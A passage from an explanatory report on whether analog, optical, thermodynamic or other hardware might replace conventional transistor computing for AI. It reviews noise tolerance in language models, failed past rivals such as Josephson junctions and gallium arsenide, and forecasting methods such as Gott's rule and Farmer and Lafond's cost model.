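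| Retrained, 4-bit digital | 66.6 | 71.3 | 41.9 | 32.2 |

Retraining recovered about half of the average loss, and Büchel and colleagues call the remaining gap in reasoning relatively large. The last row shows that a model trained to tolerate analog noise also tolerates rounding to 4-bit weights, so a digital chip gets the same benefit. Analog hardware therefore offers no gain in accuracy here, and the case for using it depends on energy or speed.

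Models may not need retraining to tolerate noise. Karfakis and Gupta rearrange a model's weights mathematically before programming them, so that no single weight or output is much larger than the rest, and a digital circuit reverses the change afterward. They simulated the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 on resistive memory one day after programming. Its average score fell from 74.4% to 27.0% without the method, but only to 72.2% with it. These results suggest that noise is a solvable problem, at least in simulation.

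#### A test on 16 flash-memory chips

Some kinds of language model also tolerate noise better than others. An ordinary model writes from left to right and can't change a word once it is written. If noise turns "water" into "wine", the rest of the answer builds on the mistake. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds, starting with the most probable words and leaving uncertain ones until more of the sentence is known.

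*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on a cluster of 16 analog chips with flash memory. Only the multiplications by fixed weights ran on the chips, and digital hardware did everything else. The table shows how much noise each model could tolerate before its result worsened by 2%, a threshold Feng and colleagues call provisional. Noise is the typical error as a fraction of the weight.

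| Parameters | Left-to-right model | Diffusion model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 125 million | 0.28 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 8 billion | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3 |

The chips' own noise level was 0.15, which the small models could tolerate but which was well above the thresholds of both large models. On the mathematics test, the left-to-right model Llama-3 fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, and the diffusion model LLaDA fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. Giving LLaDA 512 rounds instead of 256 reduced its relative loss from 10.5% to 3.9% but doubled the energy per answer.

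The small models are the fairer comparison because their training matched, whereas Llama-3 and LLaDA differ in more than how they generate text. To test the explanation, the team forced some words to be chosen early and others late. In the 45-million-parameter model, delaying the choice by eight rounds cut later mismatches from 84% to 27%. Drawing new noise in every round made no consistent difference, so the advantage doesn't come from averaging out errors. In a broader comparison on eight tests, diffusion models led by 20 to 45 percentage points at a noise level of 0.3, but this comparison was a simulation on GPUs.

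### Mixed analog and digital designs

Most researchers no longer try to run a whole model on analog hardware. Attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones, multiplies numbers the model has just produced. An analog array would have to store these numbers before multiplying by them, and repeated writing is slow and wears out many kinds of cell. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) considers storing them this way anyway and finds that noise does the most damage when it affects the first and most recent words of a text, which suggests protecting only those.

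*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) proposes a different division of work for models that split most of their weights among "experts". Attention and other parts that process every token stay digital, as do the experts most sensitive to noise, while the remaining experts run on analog arrays. In the models it covers, which have 7 and 16 billion parameters, the parts that process every token hold only 5 to 6% of the parameters, so nearly all the weights could be analog.

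That share overstates the likely savings. A 16-billion-parameter model of this type uses roughly 2.8 billion parameters for each word fragment, and about a third of those are in the parts in constant use. Even if the analog arrays used no energy, the energy for these multiplications would fall only to about a third of its current level.

In *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which software chooses between a noisy path and a precise one for each operation. Sending about two thirds of the operations down the noisy path cut estimated resource use by 45% and made the model about 8% worse at predicting text. The saving follows from assuming that a noisy operation uses a third of the resources of a precise one.

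Capacity is a more basic obstacle. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest programmable analog arrays hold about a million weights, and no analog chip holds more than 100 million. A trillion-parameter model would fill over 10,000 such chips.

### Computing with light

In an optical processor, the brightness of a beam represents an input, and the fraction of that light a modulator lets through represents a weight. The brightness of the light that emerges represents their product. A detector that collects several beams adds the products. Light travels through glass with little loss and without having to charge a wire, so a single sum can combine thousands of products across a large device.

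Precision costs as much here as it does in electronics. Light arrives in photons, and a beam that delivers N photons on average fluctuates by about √N. Matching the rounding error of b bits takes 12 × 4^b photons, or about 790,000 at 8 bits. At the infrared wavelengths used in telecommunications they carry

790,000 × 1.3 × 10^-19 ≈ 10^-13 joules

which is about 30 times the thermal minimum for an electrical sum of the same precision. Optics becomes attractive when that energy covers a very large number of products. With 10,000 products in the sum, each accounts for only 10^-17 joules.

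Size is a harder problem because components can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light, around a micrometer. A compact modulator is about 10 micrometers across and covers as much area as 16,000 of the smallest logic cells on a current chip. Photons are also difficult to store, as Perkowitz's *The physics of novel computation* points out, and beams of light barely affect one another. Most designs therefore switch back to electronics for memory and for the steps between multiplications, and each conversion uses energy.

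#### The Nature papers of 2025

Three papers in *Nature* in 2025 show how far the technology has come. In one, the American company Lightmatter described a processor that ran standard image-recognition, language and game-playing networks with close to the accuracy of digital chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, about half of Rubin's 16-bit rating. The processor was impressive for a first demonstration, but it saved no energy compared with chips already on sale.

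Lightelligence, another start-up, emphasized speed. Its accelerator used more than 16,000 optical components to multiply inputs by a 64 × 64 table of weights, and took as little as 3 nanoseconds per cycle. That speed could help with problems that need many short steps in a row, but the table holds only 4,096 weights.

Microsoft's researchers addressed the right problem by avoiding most of the conversion. Their machine sends light through a grid of weights, processes the detected signals with analog electronics and feeds them back into the light source until the values settle. It converts the result to digital form only at the end. The prototype had a grid of 256 weights and recognized simple images. The team estimated that a mature version, which nobody has built, could reach 5 × 10^14 operations per joule, more than 100 times as many as a GPU of the time.

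Companies have meanwhile found a better market for optics in moving data. Lightmatter's main products are now optical links between chips, Lightelligence also sells links, and Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optics in 2025. A link only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, so it doesn't need the precision of analog computing, and it replaces long copper wires that use a lot of energy. Better links also improve digital systems, which makes it harder for analog or optical processors to outperform them.

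#### Building one model into glass

Wright and colleagues propose optical hardware that can't be reprogrammed. A manufacturer would write a finished model into a block of glass as tiny variations in how the glass bends light, with about one parameter per cubic wavelength. At a wavelength of one micrometer, a cube one centimeter wide would hold a trillion parameters, and one ten centimeters wide would hold 10^15. High-intensity light would change how the glass responds, so the glass could also perform the steps between multiplications. Developers already replace their models about once a year, so hardware that runs only one model might be acceptable.

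The proposal rests on rough calculations, and nobody has made such a block or worked out how to train a model for it. The start-up Taalas has taken a competing digital approach, hard-wiring a language model with 8 billion parameters into an ordinary transistor chip. Wright and colleagues report that the chip runs about ten times as fast as GPUs and draws about a tenth of the power. Conventional digital computing can therefore provide part of the gain from fixed hardware.

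### Chips that make use of noise

Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips make use of random fluctuations in their circuits. Some AI methods need random samples, such as images drawn from the range of all those that look like photographs. Circuit noise can supply the randomness that digital chips have to generate with arithmetic.

One building block is the probabilistic bit, which flips between 0 and 1 at random and is 1 with probability

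P = 1 / (1 + e^(−I))

where I is its input. With an input of 0 it is 1 half the time, and with an input of 2 about 88% of the time. When many of these bits feed into one another, the network spends most of its time in patterns that fit the connections well. Reading it repeatedly gives samples from the distribution that the connections define.

Other designs use continuous voltages. If a circuit stores energy ½av² at voltage v, heat makes the voltage fluctuate with a variance of kT/a, so measuring the variance reveals 1/a. Coupled circuits can find the inverse of a matrix in the same way, which is a common and laborious calculation. But estimating a variance to within 1% takes about 20,000 independent samples, and halving the error, which adds one bit of precision, takes four times as many. The increase per bit is fourfold, as before, but here it is mostly in measurement time.

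The machines built so far are tiny. In 2025 the start-up Normal Computing described a circuit board with eight coupled cells that drew random samples and inverted small matrices, and the company has since designed a chip. Extropic, which makes probabilistic bits from transistors, estimated that its approach could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. That estimate came from a model of future hardware and a test on small pictures of clothing, so it provides little evidence about language models.

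*Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger processor, tested in simulation, ran over 1,000 times as fast as data center chips. The paper's timings against a GPU support this for only one of the two tasks. Drawing samples was nearly 2,000 times as fast (21 microseconds instead of 41 milliseconds), but updating the weights was only 18 times as fast (788 microseconds instead of 14 milliseconds). The simulation also assumed 10 gigabytes of analog memory with 16 bits of precision in each cell. That is 5 billion values, at least 50 times as many as any programmable analog chip now holds.

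### Hinton's "mortal computation"

The best-known argument against analog AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and concerns the loss of digital computing's separation between software and hardware. All digital chips of a given type follow instructions identically, so a model's weights work on any of them and outlast the machine they came from. Hinton calls this kind of computing immortal. It uses a lot of energy because transistors have to switch clearly between on and off to behave identically every time.

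In a 2022 paper, Hinton suggested giving up the ability to copy a network's weights from one machine to another. Cheap analog devices could each learn to use their own quirks, as a brain does, and might run a very large network on a few watts. But the weights one device learned would be useless in another with different quirks, so the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Backpropagation, the usual training method, doesn't suit such a device because it needs an accurate description of how the hardware computes. Hinton therefore proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which adjusts each layer of a network by comparing its responses to real and false data. On small problems it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and slightly less accurate.

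Losing the ability to share weights could matter more than the energy saved. A thousand identical digital copies of a model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy learns what the others learned. Analog devices would have to teach one another by example, as people do. A trillion 4-bit weights contain 4 × 10^12 bits, and a word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, so a student device would need to read at least 240 billion fragments to receive that much information. In 2023 Hinton concluded that digital intelligence may be better where energy is plentiful.

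The good replies apply more to running models than to training them. IBM's experiments show that weights from digital training can move to analog hardware with a modest loss. Büchel and colleagues trained their models to tolerate random errors because the errors differ from chip to chip, so the same weights should work on many devices. Teaching by example is also less wasteful than the calculation suggests, because a digital teacher can pass on the probability of every possible next fragment instead of a single choice. The copies Büchel's team trained needed only 20 billion fragments, though they started from the original model's weights.

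Another approach is to keep the shared knowledge separate from the corrections for one device. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, simulated a model with 8 billion parameters whose main weights stayed fixed while a small added set was trained to compensate for the hardware. In the simulation, part of the model's first six layers ran on analog arrays. The model scored 47 on a question-answering test without input noise. With noise, it scored 24 after ordinary fine-tuning and 44 when the method also evened out the inputs. The method still needed digital memory to accumulate adjustments too small for an analog cell to record. Without that memory, the score fell from 48 to 36 even with perfect inputs.

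Fixed hardware like the glass block avoids the problem differently. A factory could make any number of near-identical copies from one digital design file, which would preserve the knowledge.

Hinton's objection therefore holds for analog machines that learn on their own, but it is much weaker for those that run models trained on digital hardware. Running trained models would still be a large market for analog hardware. Perkowitz reports that this work, rather than training, will probably account for most of AI's energy use in the long term.

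## Is today's computing technology likely to last for generations?

None of these rivals has displaced transistor chips so far. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes only a few years after vacuum tubes had replaced electrical relays, so the early history of computing suggests that another change is due, but the many failed attempts to replace the transistor suggest that it isn't.

### How often computing has changed

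The longest record of computing costs comes from the economist William Nordhaus. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compared 253 devices and found that computers had become between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. Nordhaus divided this history into seven stages. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines and counted five paradigms, one for each underlying technology.

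| Nordhaus's stage | Dates of use | Length | Kurzweil's paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | up to about 1900 | – | – |
| Mechanical | 1623–1945 | 322 years | Mechanical |
| Electromechanical | 1902–1950 | 48 years | – |
| Relays | 1939–1944 | 5 years | Relay |
| Vacuum tubes | 1942–1961 | 19 years | Vacuum tube |
| Transistors | 1956–1979 | 23 years | Transistor |
| Microprocessors | 1971–present | 55 years so far | Integrated circuit |

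Kurzweil argued that whenever one computing paradigm runs out, "another picks up the pace". Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and thought the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade. On this view, a sixth paradigm should arrive soon.

Critics usually object that Kurzweil chose the categories. An integrated circuit consists of transistors on a single piece of silicon, so it was not a new paradigm in the sense used here. Merging the last two rows of the table gives one technology that has lasted 70 years. Someone who listed bipolar transistors, CMOS, FinFETs and GPUs separately could find a new paradigm every decade or two. Even by Nordhaus's dates, the stages since relays have become longer.

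Costs don't follow the paradigms closely either. Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation began to fall clearly faster around 1945 and again around 1985. After adjustment for inflation, it fell by less than 1% a year before 1945 and by 36% a year in the next decade. From 1975 to 1985, soon after the microprocessor appeared, it fell by only 19% a year. It fell by 52% a year over the following decade, although there was no new paradigm.

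### The challengers that failed

Superconducting switches have lost to silicon twice. In the 1950s several companies worked on the cryotron, a switch in which current in one superconducting wire stopped another from superconducting. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) recounts that by 1961 General Electric had a cryotron memory at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the time. The company abandoned the work within about a year because silicon worked at room temperature and was easier to manufacture in large arrays.

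IBM then spent nearly 20 years on the Josephson junction. In the early 1980s the program employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year. The US National Security Agency, which wanted a faster machine for breaking Soviet codes, paid about a quarter of that. A 1980 internal IBM study, looking 15 years ahead, estimated that Josephson chips could someday be three to six times as fast as silicon chips with the same power use. Some saw this as a reason to continue, but 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel. Joseph Logue, who voted to continue, argued that bad management had made it impossible to judge the technology. He took over the program for two years.

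IBM ended its Josephson computer project in 1983. According to Hayakawa (1986), in *Josephson computer technology*, it did so because silicon was improving quickly and the engineers had trouble designing a fast memory. Several laboratories in Japan continued the work, and Hayakawa's built a circuit that multiplied two 4-bit numbers in a billionth of a second. Nobody has yet sold a general-purpose Josephson computer.

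Gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that switches faster than silicon, failed even though it required no new paradigm. Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, chose it for the Cray-3. Engineers joked that it would always be the technology of the future, according to a biography of Cray quoted in *gallium arsenide vs silicon*. In 1991, after Cray's company missed a deadline, the machine's first customer, a government laboratory, canceled its order and bought a computer from Cray's former company (Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*). The Cray-3 eventually worked, and the atmospheric research center that received one describes its clock speed as the fastest of any supercomputer then available (NCAR's *CCC Cray-3*). But that machine had only two of the eight planned sections, and according to the Computer History Museum, Cray never sold another. Commentators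 blamed the company's closure in 1995 on the loss of defense money and competition from cheap microprocessors (*Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, 1995).

Early optical computers did no better. In 1990 Bell Labs demonstrated a digital processor whose switches responded to light, but it never became a product.

Predictions that silicon was finished have often been wrong too. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, a chapter from the French laboratory CEA-Leti, says that engineers warned of a barrier at 1 micrometer, then 100 nanometers, then 10, and that all three warnings were wrong. The last was partly right, because transistor gates are still longer than 10 nanometers, but chipmakers found other ways to fit more transistors on a chip.

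These failures all happened while silicon was improving quickly. If silicon gains 40% a year, a rival that starts out three times as good loses its lead in

ln 3 / ln 1.4 ≈ 3.3 years

which is less time than it takes to build an advanced chip factory. At 10% a year, the lead would last more than 11 years, and if silicon stopped improving, it would last indefinitely. The record is therefore good evidence about the next 15 to 20 years but much weaker evidence about the century after that.

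### Why established technologies persist

Silicon had an early advantage because it readily forms a thin, stable layer of insulating oxide, which transistors need. IBM's researchers struggled to make equally good insulating layers for their superconductors, and Hayakawa reports that some of their lead-alloy junctions changed behavior even when stored at room temperature.

Decades of investment have since increased that advantage. Markov attributes the success of general-purpose digital computers to economies of scale and to the large amount of software written for them. Digital circuits also give exactly reproducible results, which helps justify the huge cost of designing chips and building factories. Design software keeps improving too, and designers of analog chips lack comparable tools. Markov cites an optimization method that cut the power use of some Intel chips by 30% without a new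 kind of transistor.

Large markets also shape hardware for everyone else. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, by Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, describes the effect on scientists, who often need 64-bit arithmetic. Between Nvidia's H200 and Rubin chips, the peak speed of 16-bit matrix arithmetic rose from 989 to 4,000 trillion operations a second, while the 64-bit speed fell from 67 to 33 trillion. The paper advises scientists to adapt to hardware made for AI. It says most research teams can't risk their software on speculative machines, and that even the programs that simulate nuclear weapons can't.

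Existing hardware also affects which ideas look good. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. For decades, the available hardware suited neural networks poorly. In 2012 researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and a year later another team did similar work with a handful of GPUs. Today's hardware favors neural networks. The Transformer succeeded partly because it can process all the words of a training text at once, which keeps thousands of arithmetic units busy. An idea that worked best on spiking or analog hardware would do poorly in tests on GPUs, so few people would pay to develop the hardware it needs.

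Lock-in is probably weaker in AI than in most of computing. A few companies buy most of the chips, and some of them build their own models and software. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have already designed their own AI chips, so they could adopt a better machine without waiting for millions of customers to rewrite programs. But the machine would have to be much better, and lower energy use alone would not be enough, because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of owning and running an Nvidia H100 chip.

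#### When a rival becomes a component

A new technology can also become part of the old system, as optical links have. Splitting Infinity describes the optical companies' switch from computers to links as a bad sign for optical computing, but expresses hope that the links will give the technology a foothold.

A supporting technology can stay in that role or come to do most of the computing. Punched cards controlled looms from 1804, carried data for the American census of 1890 and later fed programs into electronic computers, but never became a computing paradigm of their own. GPUs began as accessories that drew graphics for a central processor, and now do most of the computing for AI. An analog or optical unit inside a digital chip could take over in the same way, one operation at a time. Digital circuits might then remain in every machine but do only a small share of the computing.

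### What formal forecasts add

The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its age alone. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, starts from the assumption that we are not observing it at a special moment, so the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in its total lifespan. CMOS dates from 1963. For it to last another 200 years, the present must fall within the first 63/263 of its lifespan, and the chance of that is

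63 / (63 + 200) ≈ 24%

The answer depends heavily on the category.

| What has to last | Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of 200 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks trained on GPUs | 2012 | 14 | 7% |
| Microprocessors | 1971 | 55 | 22% |
| CMOS | 1963 | 63 | 24% |
| Transistor computers | 1956 | 70 | 26% |
| Electronic digital computers | 1942 | 84 | 30% |
| Calculating machines of any kind | 1623 | 403 | 67% |
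| Calculating aids, including the abacus | about 450 BC | about 2,475 | 93% |

Gott's rule gives transistor computers, the closest match to conventional digital computing, a 26% chance of still existing in 200 years. But a technology can exist long after it loses its dominance, as vacuum tubes have in guitar amplifiers. If we count from 1961, when the last vacuum tube machine in Nordhaus's data appeared, the rule gives transistors a 25% chance of staying dominant for another 200 years.

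The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's rule is a mistake. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he applies it to a woman on her 50th birthday and gets a one-in-three chance that she will live past 150. Her age only rules out shorter lives, and any further prediction has to come from what we know about human lifespans. A follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), argues that Gott's rule correctly describes a whole population of things in progress, but can't predict how long one of them will last once we know its age.

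Gott defends the rule by testing it. Its 95% range for remaining lifetime runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, and this was right for 295 of the 312 world leaders whose time in office had ended or whose outcome was otherwise settled. But for CMOS, the range runs from 1.6 years to about 2,500, which is too wide to be much use. Gott also accepts that records of similar cases may give a more accurate forecast. We know a good deal about computing's physical limits and possible rivals, so Gott's figure is at best a starting point.

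If the risk of replacement is the same every year, a 26% chance that conventional computing lasts 200 years implies a yearly risk of about 0.7%. At 2% a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than 2%. The success of transistors so far doesn't rule out a risk that high, because they would still have had a 24% chance of surviving their first 70 years.

#### How fast forecasts go wrong

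Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took a different approach and forecast costs. They collected data on 53 improving technologies, from transistors to beer, pretended to stand at various dates in the past, and compared simple forecasts with what happened. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a steady trend plus a random shock each year. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is then

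K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to make the forecast. The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more for longer-range forecasts.

The transistor data cover 38 years, or 37 yearly changes, with K = 0.24. With these values, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 4 in either direction after 20 years and about 7,000 after 200. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors were larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Their correction raises the two factors to about 6 and 180,000.

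Even this assumes that the underlying trend never changes. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell by 39% a year, and another 200 years at that rate would reduce them by a factor of about 10^43. Starting from today's cost of around $5 per billion transistors, a dollar would then buy more transistors than the Earth has atoms. Farmer and Lafond tested their method only up to 20 years ahead, and it can't be extended to 200.

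The method is more useful for comparing two technologies. Suppose a rival costs ten times as much per operation as conventional chips, and its cost falls by about 10% a year, as the cost of solar panels has since 1980. If conventional chips no longer get cheaper, the rival has even odds of costing less after

ln 10 / 0.10 ≈ 23 years

If conventional chips also get 10% cheaper every year, the rival never reaches even odds. Conventional computing is therefore most at risk after it stops improving, if someone keeps paying to develop the rival.

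### What experts expected for 2165

In 2013 Scientific American asked eight technologists what computers would be like in about 150 years. The magazine's *Computing in 2165* reports that two of them, Stewart Brand and Ivan Sutherland, declined to guess. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler was sure that computers would still exist but did not predict what hardware they would use.

George Dyson, a historian of computing, predicted in 2013 that most important computation would be analog and that all-digital computing would be "a quaint relic". He compared this to mathematics, where most of the important numbers are real numbers, not integers. The comparison is a weak engineering argument because analog circuits lose their energy advantage when they need high precision. A better argument is that AI needs little precision, though few people were considering 4-bit neural networks at the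 time.

Other answers differed. Danny Hillis, who designed an early parallel supercomputer, thought computers might not use electronics. Michael Freedman of Microsoft expected cold, low-power Josephson computers to do the hardest tasks. Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, thought hardware might work without a central clock, as the brain does, but suspected conventional hardware would remain better for some calculations. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, said little about the underlying technology and expected computers to disappear into other objects, as electric motors have.

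None of those who described the hardware predicted that today's kind of chip would dominate. This is some evidence that it won't, but people who agree to imagine the distant future may be inclined to expect change. Their disagreement about what would replace digital chips is more informative, because it shows that no successor was obvious even to specialists, which is still true.

### Four routes to persistence

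Conventional computing could stay dominant for two centuries because it is good enough, because nothing better exists, because people deliberately halt development, or because civilization stagnates. More than one of these could be true at once.

#### It is good enough

Electric motors, which date from the 1830s, are the best precedent for a technology lasting generations. Engineers have improved them greatly but kept the same basic principle, because motors do the job cheaply. Computing could last in the same way if AI could do most of what people want on cheap chips. Splitting Infinity suggests that demand for AI computing might rise and then fall, for instance once AI has written all the apps people need.

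AI chips are still scarce, and demand for them has not yet leveled off. It might eventually do so for everyday uses, but companies and governments competing to have the most capable AI would still want more computing power. They would have a strong reason to pay for a different computing technology if conventional chips stopped improving.

#### Nothing better exists

Splitting Infinity describes a successor to silicon as a trillion-dollar bill that nobody has picked up, despite many attempts. Robert Keyes, one of IBM's best-known skeptics, wrote in 2008 that no solid-state rival to the transistor had appeared in four decades. But in 1975 Keyes had described Josephson devices as the most likely route to much faster computers, which shows how hard it is to predict which technologies will succeed.

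A reader of the Splitting Infinity essay objected that this reasoning would rule out every breakthrough. The objection has some force, because past attempts to replace conventional chips have been small. At its peak, IBM's Josephson program cost a little over $50 million a year in 2016 dollars, roughly a thousandth of TSMC's 2026 budget for factories and equipment. Today's chips also use several million times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit. The lack of a good rival is strong evidence that conventional computing will last for the next few decades. But over 200 years, with AI systems possibly doing much of the research, it would be surprising if no technology closer to that limit proved practical.

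#### Development stops deliberately

Governments might restrict computing because they fear advanced AI. Even without a ban, a technology can stall, as nuclear power did. In Farmer and Lafond's comparison, the cost of American nuclear electricity doubled or tripled over several decades, partly because making it safer was expensive, while solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper.

Advanced chips are easier to control than most technologies because only ASML sells the machines that print them. But controlling only these chips might encourage alternatives to conventional computing. Ice River, SpiNNaker2 and NorthPole were all made with older manufacturing processes, which many countries have or could acquire. A halt meant to preserve conventional computing would have to cover research on every alternative, and all the major powers would have to enforce it for generations, longer than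 any international ban on a profitable technology has lasted.

#### Civilization stagnates

Progress was once so slow that old methods of calculation stayed in use for many centuries. Nordhaus notes that Europeans used counting boards from Roman times until the Napoleonic era. Knowledge can also disappear. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device from around the first century BC, may have calculated astronomical cycles. More than a thousand years passed before anyone made comparable gearwork again.

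Progress could plausibly slow enough for today's computing technology to last for generations. Each improvement in chips takes more research than the last, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, so the number of researchers may eventually stop growing. AI could make up for that, unless AI progress has stalled too. But chips wear out, and making new ones takes machines, chemicals and skills from many countries. If a severe collapse cut those supply chains, the world would lose digital computing within a few decades.
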